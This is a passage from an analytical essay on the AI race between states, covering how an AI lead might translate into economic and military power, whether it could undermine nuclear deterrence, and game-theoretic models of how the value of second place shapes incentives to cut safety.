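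An 8-point gap could still affect future research. If each point raises researchers' productivity by 9 per cent, the leader's researchers would be about twice as productive as they would be with the follower's models. This estimate is probably too high because it relies on the engineers' own estimates. The follower's researchers can also use any model the leader sells, so the leader's research advantage comes from the models it keeps to itself.

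### From better models to national power

A country needs computing capacity to make much use of a better model. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that company can run roughly ten times as many copies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese AI to narrow little over the next two or three years, because of American export controls and China's difficulties in making chips, but is much less sure about the longer term. The American build-out faces local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist.

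Companies and public agencies also have to adopt the technology. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine-tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. The second-best model is enough for much of the work that companies and agencies do. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

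Building better drones or missiles from new designs takes factories, skilled workers and materials. A country with weaker models but more industry may be ahead in production, as China's lead in industrial robots suggests. Military procurement adds years of testing and contracting. The US Marine Corps declared its first F-35 fighters ready for combat in 2015, almost 14 years after Lockheed Martin won the contract. If the leader takes five years to turn a new model's designs into working weapons, and a follower that gets an equivalent model four months later takes four years, the follower has its weapons eight months earlier. After delivery, armed forces must still train people to use the new equipment and learn how far to trust it.

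Hacking requires few of these steps. An intelligence agency can use a better model on the day it gets one, and can copy an attack with almost no effort. A lead of a few months is much more likely to matter for hacking than for tank production, so the measured hacking lag deserves more attention than the general lag.

### Diffusion against outgrowth

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies shift power towards the countries that spread them most widely, even if other countries invent them or dominate the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, which its broad base of mechanical engineers made possible. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer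 electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to the wider American use of computers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption. They expect the later stages to determine how quickly AI has an effect. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, particularly where errors are dangerous. If they are right, a follower that gets each model four months late loses very little.

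Software has so far spread faster than electric motors did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, attribute Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion largely to coding and similar tasks. They also consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same tasks, so fast adoption does not by itself favour the leader. A more serious weakness of the historical cases is that machine tools could not invent better machine tools or do an engineer's job. AI that could do any job might design better AI and help a country overcome the skill shortages that slowed earlier technologies.

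In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that a country that led in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. One of his two main arguments is that growth could keep accelerating after AGI, in which case a country slightly ahead would always be growing faster than the rest. He also examines trade, the spread of technology and the use of resources in space, and considers scenarios in which one country ends up with more than 99 per cent of world output.

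The simplest version of accelerating growth is a curve that reaches infinity on a future date. Suppose the leader's output is 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of years left until that date, and everyone else together follows the same curve a year later, producing 1/(*x* + 1). Ten years before the date, the leader produces 10 per cent more than everyone else. One year before, it produces twice as much, and one month before, 13 times as much. The leader reaches 99 per cent of world output less than four days before the date.

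Ord's argument about generation time is a strong objection to the last part of this example, because no economy can double every few days if power stations take months to build. Even so, the leader already has two-thirds of world output a year before the date. A leader that took control of resources in space might also keep its advantage after others had caught up technologically. But other countries could narrow the lead by copying the leader or refusing to sell it materials it needed. The essay sets aside the possibility that they would use force to stop the leader. Economic dominance alone also would not let the leader disarm a nuclear rival.

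The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The comparison partly supports the outgrowth argument, because countries that did not industrialise fell far behind. But Britain, which industrialised first, did not stay ahead, because the United States and Germany adopted and improved the same technologies.

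### What would count as evidence

The case for a growing lead would be much stronger if each ECI point began to raise research productivity by more than 15 per cent, or if one company began to produce new generations of models much faster than its competitors. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. A lengthening lag would also support the case, especially if the follower's supply of chips had not worsened. For countries, the evidence would be a leading economy growing several times as fast as others with access to slightly older models, or an army putting AI-designed weapons into service within months.

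Diffusion theory would gain support if followers stayed only a few months behind even after AI systems had taken over most AI research. It would also gain support if countries that made wide use of second-best models grew as fast as the country with the best ones, and if weapons continued to take years to reach the troops. Short lags between publicly available models are weaker evidence, because the leader may not have released its best model.

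The steady lags measured so far do not rule out a sudden divergence in capability. In the example with shrinking generation times, the leader is twice as capable as the follower in month 13 and 16 times as capable by month 17.

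## Whether an AI leader could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent

Even a leader whose AI was 16 times as capable as its rival's could not safely invade that rival if enough of the rival's nuclear weapons could survive an attack and reach the leader's cities. The same threat of retaliation protects smaller nuclear powers. The rival might still become poorer and less influential. If the leader could escape retaliation, however, coming second in AI might be as bad as Bessent fears.

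In an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to let a state overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a state with a large AI lead could be able to disarm its rivals by the mid-2030s.

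The leader could try to lower three of the factors in the retaliation formula: the chance that weapons survive, the chance that launch orders get through, and the chance that warheads penetrate defences.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter, while shipping makes the background noisier. In a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide.

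AI could combine many weak signals to find submarines, such as sounds, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and the surface wake that satellite radar can sometimes detect. Pimpale imagines a large constellation of radar satellites, supplemented by lasers that he says could spot submarines 200 metres down in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would only glimpse a submarine, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Today's drones can't operate for long, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them.

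The defender can confuse the search for its submarines by playing recordings of their sound underwater or sending out drones that imitate them. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, behind their own sensors. Fearon mentions a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Baikal, Lake Qinghai and Lake Superior, where an enemy navy could not follow.

Mobile missiles on land look easier for AI to find, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. But a launcher can move after the last sighting. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead can destroy any launcher within an area of 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs about 25 warheads to be sure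 of destroying it. If the missile arrives in 10 minutes, the attacker needs about three warheads, or about 11 if the launcher drives twice as fast.

AI would help an attacker most by showing where every launcher is at the same moment, using up-to-date sightings. The defender can make this harder by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers and sending fewer radio signals, none of which requires advanced AI.

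Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining so much sensor data may be computationally intractable, meaning even an extremely advanced computer could not do it in time. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim. An attacker might not need an exact solution, although a good approximation that missed one submarine would be of little use.

### Disabling command and communications

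An AI lead is likely to matter first in hacking. AI-assisted hackers might blind early-warning systems or delay launch orders. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, adds that fake messages could perfectly imitate people in the nuclear chain of command.

The most obvious protection against hacking is an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. Fearon also suggests combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, so finding them would not help an attacker destroy them. Fearon also points out that disabling communications is usually temporary. The attacker would still have to launch a first strike and destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact.

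Hackers cannot safely test a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear forces on the real network, because a defender who discovered the test could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war. They have to practise on a model instead, and the details they need to build it are secret. They may also need continuous access to the real network for months, which gives the defender time to notice them.

A state can also arrange for retaliation without an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if the country has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

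Such arrangements make disabling the command system much less useful, but they also make accidental war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz (2026) makes the related argument that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. An AI leader that threatened a rival's deterrent could therefore make its own cities less safe, even if it never attacked.

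### Intercepting the missiles

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, missile defences have to detect it, predict its path, distinguish its warheads from any decoys and hit the warheads. AI could improve the tracking and sorting, and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But it would need training data on decoys, and rivals try to hide that data or falsify it during missile tests.

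Cost has been a bigger obstacle. Winter-Levy says a missile defense system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's, could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by automating design, testing and paperwork. A country with a large AI lead could then build interceptors for less than its rival spends on missiles.

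Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. He imagines a $1 million missile and an interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. He also cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. This is possible, as Pimpale argues that expensive components could become much cheaper too.

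If the attacker first destroys most of the missiles on the ground, it can afford to spend more, relative to the rival, on intercepting each one that remains. It would still need many interceptors, perhaps tens of thousands in orbit, and the rival would see them being launched. The rival could respond with more decoys or with hypersonic missiles that change course. It could also avoid missile defences altogether with a weapon like Poseidon, the nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing. Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle weapons into the attacker's territory in advance.

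### Why the attacker needs near-certainty

Suppose a state has six submarines at sea, each with 48 warheads, and 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each. Assume the attacker has already dealt with the rest of the state's nuclear forces. It has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and these chances are independent. The table shows the probability that no warhead reaches the attacker's territory. Each row adds an ability to those in the rows above, and all the numbers are invented.

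| What the attacker can do | Chance of escaping retaliation |
|---|---|
| Find and destroy weapons | 32% |
| Also intercept 90% of warheads | 80% |
| Also have a 50% chance of blocking every launch order | 90% |

Interception helps a great deal against the launchers, because on average only one survives, carrying one warhead. It hardly helps against a surviving submarine, since a few of its 48 warheads would almost certainly get through. Success on one route can make up for failures on another, but the combination must be nearly perfect. Here the attacker still has a 1 in 10 chance of losing at least one city.

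If an attacker considers retaliation 100 times as bad as the prize is good, it can accept only about a 1 per cent chance of retaliation. In the example without interception or hacking, the risk is that low only if the attacker's chance of missing each target is about 1 in 10,000 or less.

An AI system that can find one launcher can probably find the rest. If so, the attacker is more likely to destroy the whole arsenal than if each launcher's survival were independent of the others, but a single unforeseen trick by the defender could also save most of it.

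Fearon's strongest argument is that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of success, because the attack would involve thousands of steps that had never been tried together, against an enemy trying to deceive the attacker. This objection applies fully to the simultaneous strike but less to tracking, which a navy can rehearse for years and check against later sightings, as the Americans did with Soviet submarines. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president who acted on that report would be risking American cities if it were wrong.

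An AI leader may benefit even if it could destroy only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. By Kroenig's reasoning, a leader that expected to lose two cities instead of 20 could take bigger risks in a crisis, even if it never wanted to attack. AI could therefore give the leader some bargaining power long before it made a fully disarming strike possible.

### How fast each side can adapt

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves a state's ability to attack faster than its rival can respond. New hardware takes years to build. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and even modest changes to warheads usually take about a decade. But the attacker also has to build satellites, drones and interceptors, which gives its rival years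 of warning.

A breakthrough in software would be more dangerous. If a new model could locate launchers in images the United States already had, China might not know that its missiles had become vulnerable. It would then have no reason to rush to deploy the netting and dummy launchers that could protect them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this scenario more plausible if AI progress suddenly speeds up, although they expect armed forces to need time to test and trust the AI's results.

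Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they expect the world to become more dangerous whoever wins, because states will take desperate measures to preserve their ability to retaliate. They are unsure whether AGI will threaten deterrence. Nuclear weapons rely on old, simple technology and are mostly not networked, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be open to attack.

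In a middle case, AI defeats some arsenals and not others. A 98 per cent chance of destroying any one submarine is far too low against the state in the example, but it might be enough against a state with only one at sea. Fearon uses North Korea to show how well nuclear weapons protect a weak state, and so far they have. But his technical argument is about forces designed to survive a sophisticated attack, and a small or poorly hidden arsenal would probably become vulnerable first. Minimum deterrence could fail for Britain or North Korea while Russia, China and the United States could still deter each other.

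### The argument from unknown routes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, name several ways AI might defeat a deterrent, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide. They also warn of weapons that nobody can foresee today. They suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

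No list of known obstacles can prove that a deterrent is safe. In 1935 no defence ministry could have assessed the threat from an atomic bomb, because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. Seven years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A superintelligence might make discoveries of similar importance much faster.

But the argument doesn't establish how likely an unknown route is. People who put the chance at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent can both accept every step. Unknown discoveries could also help the defender, such as better ways to hide. Whatever the AI invented, its owner would still have to build it, use it against every target and trust it without a full test.

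Fearon compares this kind of debate to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If the defender disconnects its computers, someone can reply that the AI will brainwash the operators. If the defender smuggles in bombs, they can say the AI will find them all. Fearon answers that some limits apply to any intelligence. For example, it cannot break the laws of physics or predict the choice of a general who decides by tossing a coin in private.

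These limits rule out omniscience but not every effective attack, since a weapon can work without perfect prediction. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take a more defensible position. They concede that AI might threaten deterrence in ways nobody can yet predict, and they ask governments to watch for sudden progress. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AGI race, assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate completely and that the loser will have no second strike. Its conclusions depend on this assumption, which nobody has established.

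### Dominance without an occasion for nuclear retaliation

An AI leader may not need to disarm its rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "subnuclear dominance" for the ability to subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. The leader might win wars in other countries, keep hackers inside the rival's networks, influence the rival's politics or make the rival's economy depend on the leader's AI.

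Goldstein and Salib think nuclear threats are least useful in wars over other countries. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. If China won the AI race, they argue, the United States would probably lose much of its power to intervene around the world, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

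Nuclear threats are even less believable when each loss is small. Suppose a state values its independence at 50 and would lose 950 in a nuclear war. By the formula for standing firm in a crisis, it could accept a 5 per cent risk of war to stay independent. Now suppose the leader takes that independence away in 50 equal steps, such as control of one industry after another. Each step is worth only 1, so the state can accept a risk of about 0.1 per cent to prevent it. The state would eventually lose its independence, even though no single step would justify a nuclear threat.

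A state that notices the pattern can try to set a red line early, but it may find it hard to decide where. Companies may adopt the leader's AI because it is cheap and useful, and the government may not know who is behind a cyberattack or a political campaign. A threat to destroy a city over a software contract would not be credible.

Fearon and Winter-Levy reply that coercing a nuclear-armed state is difficult even with an overwhelming economic advantage. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they have not persuaded it to give up its weapons. This is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state can refuse open demands, but weaker evidence about a state that depends on its rival, because North Korea trades little with the United States and its people have almost no access to foreign media. A country that ran its hospitals, banks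 and power stations on a rival's AI would have much more to lose by refusing.

Nuclear weapons would still make it safer for that country to seize foreign data centres or cut off the leader's AI services. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports because it had not paid its debts. A nuclear-armed state would have much less reason to fear a blockade. It might suffer a severe recession, but it could choose to accept that. The value of having this choice would depend on whether the state had kept alternatives, such as slightly older models running on its own computers.

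Political manipulation is the hardest case for deterrence because it could change what the government wants. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the Soviet Union from collapsing, and they would not protect a state whose voters or officials had come to share the AI leader's preferences. Fearon considers persuasion on that scale fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and distrustful instead, as he thinks social media already has. That would still weaken a country without giving the leader control of it.

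### States without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the others are also far from the front of the AI race. Against them, an AI leader would not have to find submarines or intercept missiles. Fearon expects AI to have its most direct military effect against these states, through better targeting, drones and hacking. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could produce similar advantages on a larger scale.

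These states may still be able to defend themselves. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders on land, because attacking troops must expose themselves as they advance. The Taliban outlasted a two-decade American occupation despite an enormous technological disadvantage, though Afghanistan suffered terribly. Distance, difficult terrain and a trading partner's interest in peace can all help, as they did before nuclear weapons existed.

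Many non-nuclear states rely on an ally's nuclear protection, which could weaken before the ally's own security does. If the United States fell behind in AI, allies that doubted its protection would have a reason to build their own nuclear weapons. They might also use AI to threaten a nuclear neighbour. South Korea already has plans to attack North Korea's nuclear forces with conventional missiles, and the Modern War Institute asks how better AI targeting would affect a crisis between them. North Korea might then have to worry that a country without nuclear weapons could destroy its deterrent.

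## How the value of second place changes the incentive to race

Nobody knows how much the loser of an AI race would keep, even if it had nuclear weapons. Companies and governments still have to decide how fast to go, and the worse they expect second place to be, the more risk they have reason to take to avoid it. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice, and most imply that a better second place makes a race safer. The models differ on whether fear of a disaster that would strike everyone can restrain the competitors when second place is worth nothing.

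### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

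Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, second place is worth 1 − *e* to the team, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team does not care who wins.

Suppose there are two evenly matched teams, and both plan to be completely safe. One of them could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent by skipping some tests, but if it won, its AI would have a chance *r* of causing a disaster. Its expected payoffs are

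careful: 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *e*)

hasty: 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3(1 − *e*)

The team is better off skipping the tests as long as the risk, *r*, is less than 2*e*/7. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the team will accept a risk of up to 29 per cent. If the loser keeps 90 per cent of the prize, the limit falls to about 3 per cent, or about 2 per cent if the shortcut could cause a disaster no matter who won.

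The word "enmity" is slightly misleading, because *e* is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster. If coming second would leave a state 100 units worse off than winning, and a disaster would leave it 1,000 units worse off, its enmity is 0.1 even if it hates its rival. A worse disaster lowers *e*, which makes teams more careful in this model.

In the full model, every team adjusts its safety until none can do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin over the second team, *m*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety to *s* − *m*. Its expected payoff is then *s* − *m* if it overtakes and *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile if *es* is greater than *m*, so the leader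 can deter it only by keeping its own safety at or below *m*/*e*. With a margin of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent if enmity is 1, but zero if enmity is 0.1.

The table shows the chance of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The figures come from applying Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

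| Enmity | Teams | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 3% | 12% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With five competitors, a careful team will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and enmity between them is low. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of five is unlikely to be a weak team.

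Information also tends to increase the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is close behind can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams are ignorant, but keeping them ignorant is hard because AI companies publish their test scores.

### When a shared disaster deters nobody

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. In his model, two states can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *p*. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a loss of *D*, whoever deployed it. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower keeps a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

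leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A state deploys as soon as it would rather lead than follow. The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better once

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

This trigger does not depend on *D*, so two states that expected an unsafe AGI to kill everyone would deploy at the same point as two states that expected it to cause a recession.

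Tan compares the trigger with two other values of *V*. The leader breaks even, relative to a world in which nobody deploys, when *V* reaches (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*). The two states together break even at (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*, which he treats as the social optimum. This second formula counts the disaster twice because it affects both states.

Suppose *I* is 10, *p* is 0.8 and *D* is 100, so that the disaster has an expected cost of 20 to each state.

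| Follower's share (*S*) | Trigger | Leader breaks even | Social optimum | Break-even minus trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 41.7 | 62.5 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 46.9 | 62.5 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 31.3 | 53.6 | 62.5 | 22 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |

If the AGI is worth 20 and the follower gets nothing, the leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower 20. Each state therefore hurries to deploy, even though both would be better off on average if neither did. Tan calls the range between the trigger and the break-even value the "suicide region", and the last column gives its width. His Proposition 3 subtracts the two values in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but he is right that the region widens as *D* grows. If *D* doubles to 200 and the follower gets nothing, the break-even value rises to 62.5 while the trigger stays at 12.5, so states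 still deploy at the same AGI values but can expect a loss at more of them.

A small share for the follower helps less than one might expect. Raising it from nothing to 0.2 delays deployment until the AGI is worth 20.8, but the leader also gives up a fifth of the prize and needs a larger one to break even, so the harmful region does not shrink. It closes only when the share reaches a critical value:

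*S*\* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*)

In the example, *S*\* is 0.4. At that share, an AGI worth 62.5 gives the leader and the follower a payoff of zero each, which is why all three values meet. If *D* is 1,000, *S*\* rises to 0.49. Preventing a reckless race when the possible disaster is enormous would therefore require almost equal shares.

The cancellation also requires both states to think their AGIs are equally safe. Suppose the follower gets nothing, and a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 75 per cent chance. Letting the rival go first now adds 5 to the expected loss from disaster, and the state's trigger falls from 12.5 to 6.25. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so a state that trusts its own AGI more than its rival's has more reason to hurry the worse it thinks a disaster would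 be.

### The comparison with a nuclear first strike

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps what it has, which counts as zero, because a rival that fears retaliation will not attack it either. If *p* is now the chance that a first strike destroys all the rival's weapons, attacking pays only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

With the same numbers as before, the prize must be worth more than 37.5, or more than 262.5 if *D* is 1,000. Better-hidden weapons also raise the threshold. If *D* is 100 but a strike has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the threshold is 1,000. The prospect of a worse nuclear war therefore restrains the attacker, whereas the prospect of a worse AI disaster doesn't change Tan's trigger. In a shorter article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan wrote that mutually assured destruction stops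 being a deterrent and becomes "merely a baseline condition".

The nuclear threshold has the same formula as the leader's break-even value in the AI race when *S* is zero. The two cases differ only because nothing happens to a state that waits in the nuclear standoff, whereas in the AI race its rival deploys and it faces an expected loss of 20. Tan assumes this difference between the technologies and uses algebra to derive its consequences.

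The assumption can fail for nuclear weapons too, because states whose weapons are vulnerable to attack are also under pressure to strike first. Secure second-strike forces made it safe to wait. For AI, the equivalent would be a reason to think that a rival will not deploy a dangerous system merely because it can.

### Will the rival go ahead if you wait?

Suppose a state thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will deploy if it waits, and that otherwise neither will. If the follower gets nothing, the trigger becomes

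*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

When *q* is 1, the trigger is 12.5, which is Tan's result. It rises to 15 when *q* is 0.9 and to 25 when *q* is 0.5. The size of the disaster, *D*, cancels out only if a state is certain its rival will go ahead. When *q* is 0.9, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the trigger from 15 to 37.5.

Waiting could also make the eventual AGI safer. Tan lets safety improve with research time, but he compares leading and following at a single moment, so the follower gains nothing from the delay. If holding back delayed the rival's deployment by a year and raised the chance of safety from 80 to 90 per cent, the original trigger would double from 12.5 to 25. A larger *D* would raise it further.

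Tan replies that he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That assumption is reasonable if the rival can't tell that anyone has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine what happens when the rival can tell. In their model, two firms advance a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends when both firms have stopped. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

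If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they eventually stop racing, unless disaster strikes first. Beyond a certain level of danger, neither would want to continue even if its rival stood still, so a firm that stops there knows the other will too. In one example, a firm's prize grows at a rate *b* as its technology advances, and *g* measures how strongly its share of the prize depends on its lead. Both firms then stop by the time the rate of disaster reaches *b* + *g*/2. If *b* is 0.3 a year and a lead does not affect the shares, so that *g* is 0, the firms stop by the time the risk reaches about 26 per cent a year. If a lead matters more, so that *g* is 1, they may continue until the risk reaches about 55 per cent a year.

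Slow detection can remove the limit. A firm that stops falls further behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection usually takes too long, racing forever becomes a stable outcome and disaster is eventually certain. Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, and when trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

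These results complicate the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. A team may be tempted to cut back on safety if it knows how close a rival is, but it can also stop more easily if it knows the rival has stopped. Inspectors would probably reveal both how close the rival is and whether it has stopped. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while the rival is years from AGI, but to provoke a rushed deployment when the rival is about to finish.

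Statements by AI executives are consistent with the idea that each company's choice depends on what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

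*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in a race. Its 338 participants, in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also brought a higher immediate payoff but increased that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

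Players took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They responded more to each other than to the level of risk. When the race was level, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round nearly doubled the odds that a player would take the unsafe option next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on what both players had just done.

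Tan's explanation can't account for the players' insensitivity to risk, even though the finding appears to support him. Each player's risk in the experiment was private, so it did not cancel out, and his model predicts that a larger private penalty will deter. The players' response to rivals is more relevant to his assumption, since it suggests that a cautious move can make the other side more cautious. But Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses, and people playing for small sums may behave differently from governments.

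### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), allows for a rival that holds back. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from the added risk. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from a half to 1 − *x*.

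If both countries are developing at the normal pace, accelerating gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected winnings and costs it *c*. Restraint is therefore stable if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

Suppose first place is worth 100, and accelerating again raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. If second place is worth nothing, the expected gain is 20, so restraint is stable only if the expected loss from the added risk of disaster is more than 20. If second place is worth 90, the expected gain is only 2. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for each country, restraint is stable only when accelerating adds more than 2 percentage points of risk in the first case, or 0.2 in the second.

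When *c* is too small, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. When *c* is large enough, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. If one country is already accelerating, both will incur *c* whatever the other does, so *c* cancels out of the other's decision and it may as well accelerate too. Tan found the same cancellation. He agrees with Abraham and colleagues about how to respond to a rival that is racing, but they disagree about whether the rival has to be racing.

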